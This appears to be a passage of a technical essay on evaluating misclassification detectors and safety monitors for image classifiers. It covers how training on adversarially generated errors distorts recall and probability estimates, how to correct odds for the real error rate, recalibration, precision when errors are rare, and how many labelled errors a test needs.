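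Yin and colleagues' main method avoids part of this problem by attacking the detectors instead of the classifier. To train detector k, they alter images from all the other classes so that the detector accepts each one as a natural member of k. Every detector therefore gets examples from every other class, regardless of which class an untargeted attack on the classifier would have moved each image to.

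The classifier may still label many of these altered images correctly, so they aren't necessarily errors. Detector k becomes a second classifier that decides whether an image really belongs to class k. It might also catch an unaltered image of a dog that the first classifier labels a cat, but Yin and colleagues evaluated their detectors on attacked images and did not measure this.

### Recall by class

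Reporting recall separately for each predicted class exposes the skew, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose a detector in the three-class example flags every prediction of B and nothing else. Its recall is 80% on generated errors and 30% on natural ones. By predicted class, its recall is 100% for B and zero for A and C. The false-alarm rate needs the same breakdown, because this detector also flags every correct prediction of B.

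The breakdown of recall by class has to use natural errors, so it requires more labels. If a test set has 15 natural errors in a class and the detector flags 12 of them, the measured recall is 80%, but the true value could plausibly be from 55% to 93%. Engineers should therefore report the number of errors next to each percentage.

Grouping the errors by true class can reveal a different failure. In a clinic where drusen are rare, a detector could miss every error on retinal scans that show drusen and still have high overall recall.

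## Whether the detector's error estimates hold at real error rates

Training on attack-made errors can make a detector overestimate the chance of error instead of underestimating it. Suppose engineers train a detector on 1,000 attack-made errors and 1,000 correct predictions, and it learns to sort predictions into two groups. The high-risk group has 900 errors and 100 correct predictions, so the detector estimates a 0.90 chance of error there. The low-risk group has the other 100 errors and 900 correct predictions, so the estimate there is 0.10.

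In use, the classifier makes 10,000 predictions, of which 200 are wrong. If natural errors split between the groups in the same way, the high-risk group contains 180 errors and 980 correct predictions. The detector's estimates add up to 1,928 errors, nearly ten times the real number.

Estimates this high lead to bad decisions. Suppose, as before, that sending a case to a doctor is a twentieth as bad as missing an error, so the threshold for sending a case is 5%. Both groups' estimates are above 5%, so the doctor sees all 10,000 cases. That is as bad as missing 500 errors, whereas the system would have missed only 200 without the detector.

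Medical researchers have measured the same inflation. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using training data in which 19% were. They balanced the data by either dropping benign cases, repeating malignant ones, or creating synthetic malignant ones. The estimated odds of malignancy were then about 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. Going from 19% to 50% malignant multiplies the odds by 4.2, so the changed mix explains nearly all of the inflation. The AUROC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, so it did not reveal the inflation.

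Balancing didn't improve the ranking either. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for rare classes, describes a similar result for 1,566 models built from health records. If errors generated by attacks improve a detector's ranking, the gain probably comes from the content of the new examples, since balancing alone rarely helps.

### Correcting the estimates

An engineer can undo inflation that comes only from the mix. Let s be the share of errors in the training set and π the real error rate. An estimate g has odds of g/(1 − g), and the correction is

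corrected odds = g/(1 − g) · [π/(1 − π)] · [(1 − s)/s]

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of errors and correct predictions estimates a 0.80 probability that a prediction is wrong, which is odds of 4. If the classifier's real error rate is 2%, the estimate is corrected by multiplying those odds by 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The corrected odds are 0.082, which is a probability of about 0.075.

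In the two-group example, the error estimate of 0.90 becomes 0.155 and the estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.0023. The estimates now add up to 200 errors, and the doctor reviews only the 1,160 high-risk cases. Reviewing them is as bad as missing 58 errors, and the system also misses 20 errors, so the total is equivalent to 78 missed errors.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that the prediction for an input x is wrong are

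odds(x) = π/(1 − π) · p(x | wrong)/p(x | right)

Here p(x | wrong) is how common x is among errors, and p(x | right) is how common it is among correct predictions. The error rate is s in the training set and π in real use. If the ratio p(x | wrong) / p(x | right) is the same in both, the correction only has to replace s with π. Elkan (2001) proves the general result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

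The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so an engineer could also keep the original estimates and move the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 72% on the original estimates is equivalent to 5% on the corrected ones.

The measured value of π is also uncertain. If 20 of 1,000 randomly sampled predictions are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, but the real rate could plausibly be from 1.3% to 3.1%. An estimate of 0.80 would then correct to between 5% and 11%. The error rate can also change after deployment. If it rose to 6%, the same 0.80 would correct to 20%. But a new scanner that raises the error rate may also cause new kinds of errors, which the formula can't correct for.

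### When the correction fails

Applied to a detector, Elkan's assumption is that only the proportion of errors changes between training and use. Errors produced by attacks must therefore be distributed like natural errors, and correct predictions must be distributed the same way in training as in use. The second condition can fail too, because classifiers are often more confident on their own training images than on new ones.

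Suppose the high-risk group contains 90% of the errors caused by adversarial attacks but only half of the natural errors. The table shows the results for the same 10,000 predictions.

| Group | Corrected estimate | Predictions | Errors expected | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 15.5% | 1,080 | 168 | 100 |
| Low-risk | 0.23% | 8,920 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 188 | 200 |

The detector's estimate of the total number of errors is nearly right, but the low-risk predictions, which the system accepts, contain five times as many errors as the detector estimates. An engineer who compared only the estimated and actual totals would miss this.

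The correction can even make the estimates worse. A detector that has learned only to spot alterations gives unaltered inputs error estimates close to zero. Adjusting those estimates from balanced training data to a 2% error rate then divides the odds of error by 49.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the correction on synthetic examples, using SMOTE to balance five tabular datasets for boosted decision trees. SMOTE creates new rare-class cases by interpolating between real ones. The calibration error, the average gap between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after. Fitting a new scale to held-out real data reduced it to 0.026, but the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.835.

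Liu hypothesizes that interpolation changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Attacks could change its appearance more, because they start from correct predictions and don't use natural errors. But the boosted trees already had a calibration error of 0.082 without SMOTE, so much of the problem came from the model, and correcting for class proportions couldn't be expected to fix that part.

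Fitting a new scale is called recalibration. Platt scaling, one common method, fits an S-shaped curve from the detector's scores to the observed outcomes. If the scores are log-odds, the correction above shifts this curve sideways, so Platt scaling can learn it from the data. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, which makes it more flexible, but it needs more errors to fit.

Neither method is guaranteed to work. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against automatically applying Platt scaling to a model whose training set was balanced by dropping common cases. They conclude that it may be suitable if it would also have calibrated a model trained on all the data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which recalibration couldn't always correct the probabilities. Recalibration can't separate natural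 errors from correct predictions that have the same score. If untargeted attacks have skewed the ranking between classes, a single recalibration curve can't fix it.

### A good AUROC can hide a poor alarm

Even perfectly corrected estimates don't guarantee a useful alarm, because precision drops when errors are rare. The two-group detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, assuming again that natural errors behave like attack-made ones. At an error rate of 2%, its precision is

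0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 16%

About five of every six alarms are false. The detector would need a false-alarm rate below 2% to reach 50% precision with the same recall.

A detector with a lower AUROC can have a better alarm. The table compares the two-group detector, A, with detector B, which catches fewer errors but rarely flags correct predictions. The last two rows give the total loss from reviews and missed errors, expressed as an equivalent number of missed errors. Without a detector, this loss is 200.

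| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Errors flagged, of 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Correct predictions flagged, of 9,800 | 980 | 98 |
| Precision | 16% | 51% |
| Cost if a review is 1/20 as bad as a missed error | 78 | 110 |
| Cost if a review is 1/5 as bad as a missed error | 252 | 140 |

An engineer can't choose between detectors A and B from AUROC alone, because the better choice depends on the cost of a review. A is better when reviews are cheap. When they are expensive, using A is worse than having no detector, while B still helps.

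### What a detector does for the whole system

Guerin and colleagues propose three metrics for safety monitors, which include misclassification detectors. Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the performance that the system loses. If every error is equally harmful, these metrics are the shares of all predictions that are caught errors, missed errors and false alarms, respectively. Detector A would have a Safety Gain of 0.018, a Residual Hazard of 0.002 and an Availability Cost of 0.098.

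Safety Gain can be misleading on its own. In one test on CIFAR-10 images, some with altered brightness, a monitor that used the classifier's internal features had a Safety Gain of 0.074 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. The classifier was wrong on about 32% of the images, so the monitor flagged 23% of the errors and 23% of the correct predictions, which is no better than flagging images at random.

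The metrics can also measure consequences instead of counting errors. In the driving simulator, a monitor for the pedestrian detector caught about three-quarters of the frames with errors, and only 6.5% of all frames were false alarms. But each alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, which could last up to 220 frames. The monitor prevented half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%.

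False alarms can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that checks possible emergency landing sites for a drone. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they evaluated each site separately, but only about a third when they evaluated where the drone finally landed, because rejecting a safe site sometimes left the drone with a worse option.

A monitor may make a system worse overall. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets of unfamiliar, noisy, altered and attacked images, and found them no more accurate than a random monitor. On familiar images of traffic signs, the classifier alone had a correlation score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adding a monitor that cancelled suspicious predictions lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64.

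These monitors were designed to find unusual inputs, and poorly placed thresholds may have caused much of the damage. In one test, a monitor flagged 99% of the familiar traffic signs. Tests of a detector should still include the classifier on its own, because comparing detectors only with each other can't show that all of them do harm.

### Testing errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A deployed detector will encounter unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating detectors on both in one test. Their system uses one score for whether the input is familiar and another for whether the prediction is correct, and it accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds.

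One of their metrics, DS-F1, is the highest harmonic mean of two quantities that any pair of thresholds achieves. The first is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, counting every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. The second is the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. Another metric, DS-AURC, averages the error rate among accepted predictions as the share of familiar inputs accepted increases, using the best pair of thresholds for each share.

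Both metrics use thresholds chosen on the test data, so they show what a system could achieve with ideal settings. Li and colleagues also tested thresholds chosen in advance. They set the thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then tested the system on CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The system reached 26.0, about one point above the 24.9 for the better of the two scores alone. With thresholds chosen on the test data, it would have reached 31.9, about six points higher.

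A joint score for detecting unfamiliar objects and ordinary errors is useful for judging a whole system, but it may not show which of the two the detector finds well. Training on attacks might help it find unfamiliar objects but not ordinary errors, so a test should also report a separate score for each.

### How many natural errors a test needs

Suppose an engineer wants evidence that a detector catches at least 95% of natural errors. If its true recall were exactly 95%, the chance of catching 59 errors in a row would be

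0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

If the detector catches all 59 errors in a test set, the result supports a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. At an error rate of 2%, finding 59 errors takes about 2,950 labelled inputs on average. If the detector misses one error, supporting the same claim takes 93 errors, or about 4,650 inputs.

Even a good detector will often fail this test, since one with a true recall of 98% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 errors. A detector that flags everything will always pass, so the engineer has to set the threshold before the test and report the false-alarm rate too. The 2,950 inputs include about 2,890 correct predictions, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about one percentage point.

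The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If 59 video frames show the same misclassified pedestrian, they provide little more evidence than one frame. Labelling only the flagged predictions takes less work and measures precision, but it can't reveal errors the detector missed.

### A fair test of attack-made errors

A fair test begins with a random sample of unaltered inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used. The engineer sets part of the sample aside and doesn't use it to train the classifier or the detector, choose the attack, set the threshold or recalibrate the estimates. Ferreira and colleagues similarly kept their benchmark's test images out of training for both the classifier and the monitors.

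Every approach then gets the same number of other labelled inputs. With a budget of 5,000 at an error rate of 2%, each has about 100 natural errors to use:

- The softmax baseline uses them to recalibrate its confidence.
- A detector trained on natural errors uses some for training and the rest for recalibration.
- A detector trained on attack-made errors uses them all for recalibration and takes its seeds from the classifier's training set.
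- A detector trained on both kinds divides the natural errors in the same way as the second detector.

If the second detector and the last one have the same architecture, comparing them measures what the attacks add. The engineer should train each detector several times with different random starting values and report the number of attack queries separately.

The test should also include errors from an attack the detector wasn't trained on, and altered images that the classifier still classifies correctly. Results against fixed attacks are weak evidence of how well the detector would do against an attacker who knows the detector and can design inputs to evade it.

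The engineer should also report results by class, but repeating the 59-error test for each of ten classes would take at least 29,500 labelled inputs at an error rate of 2%. Most projects will therefore have to accept wide margins of error for individual classes.

Small differences between detectors are also hard to confirm. Suppose two detectors with the same false-alarm rate are tested on the same 200 natural errors. The first catches 160, including 20 that the second misses, and the second catches 150, including 10 that the first misses. If the detectors were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Finding those 200 errors would already have taken about 10,000 labelled inputs.
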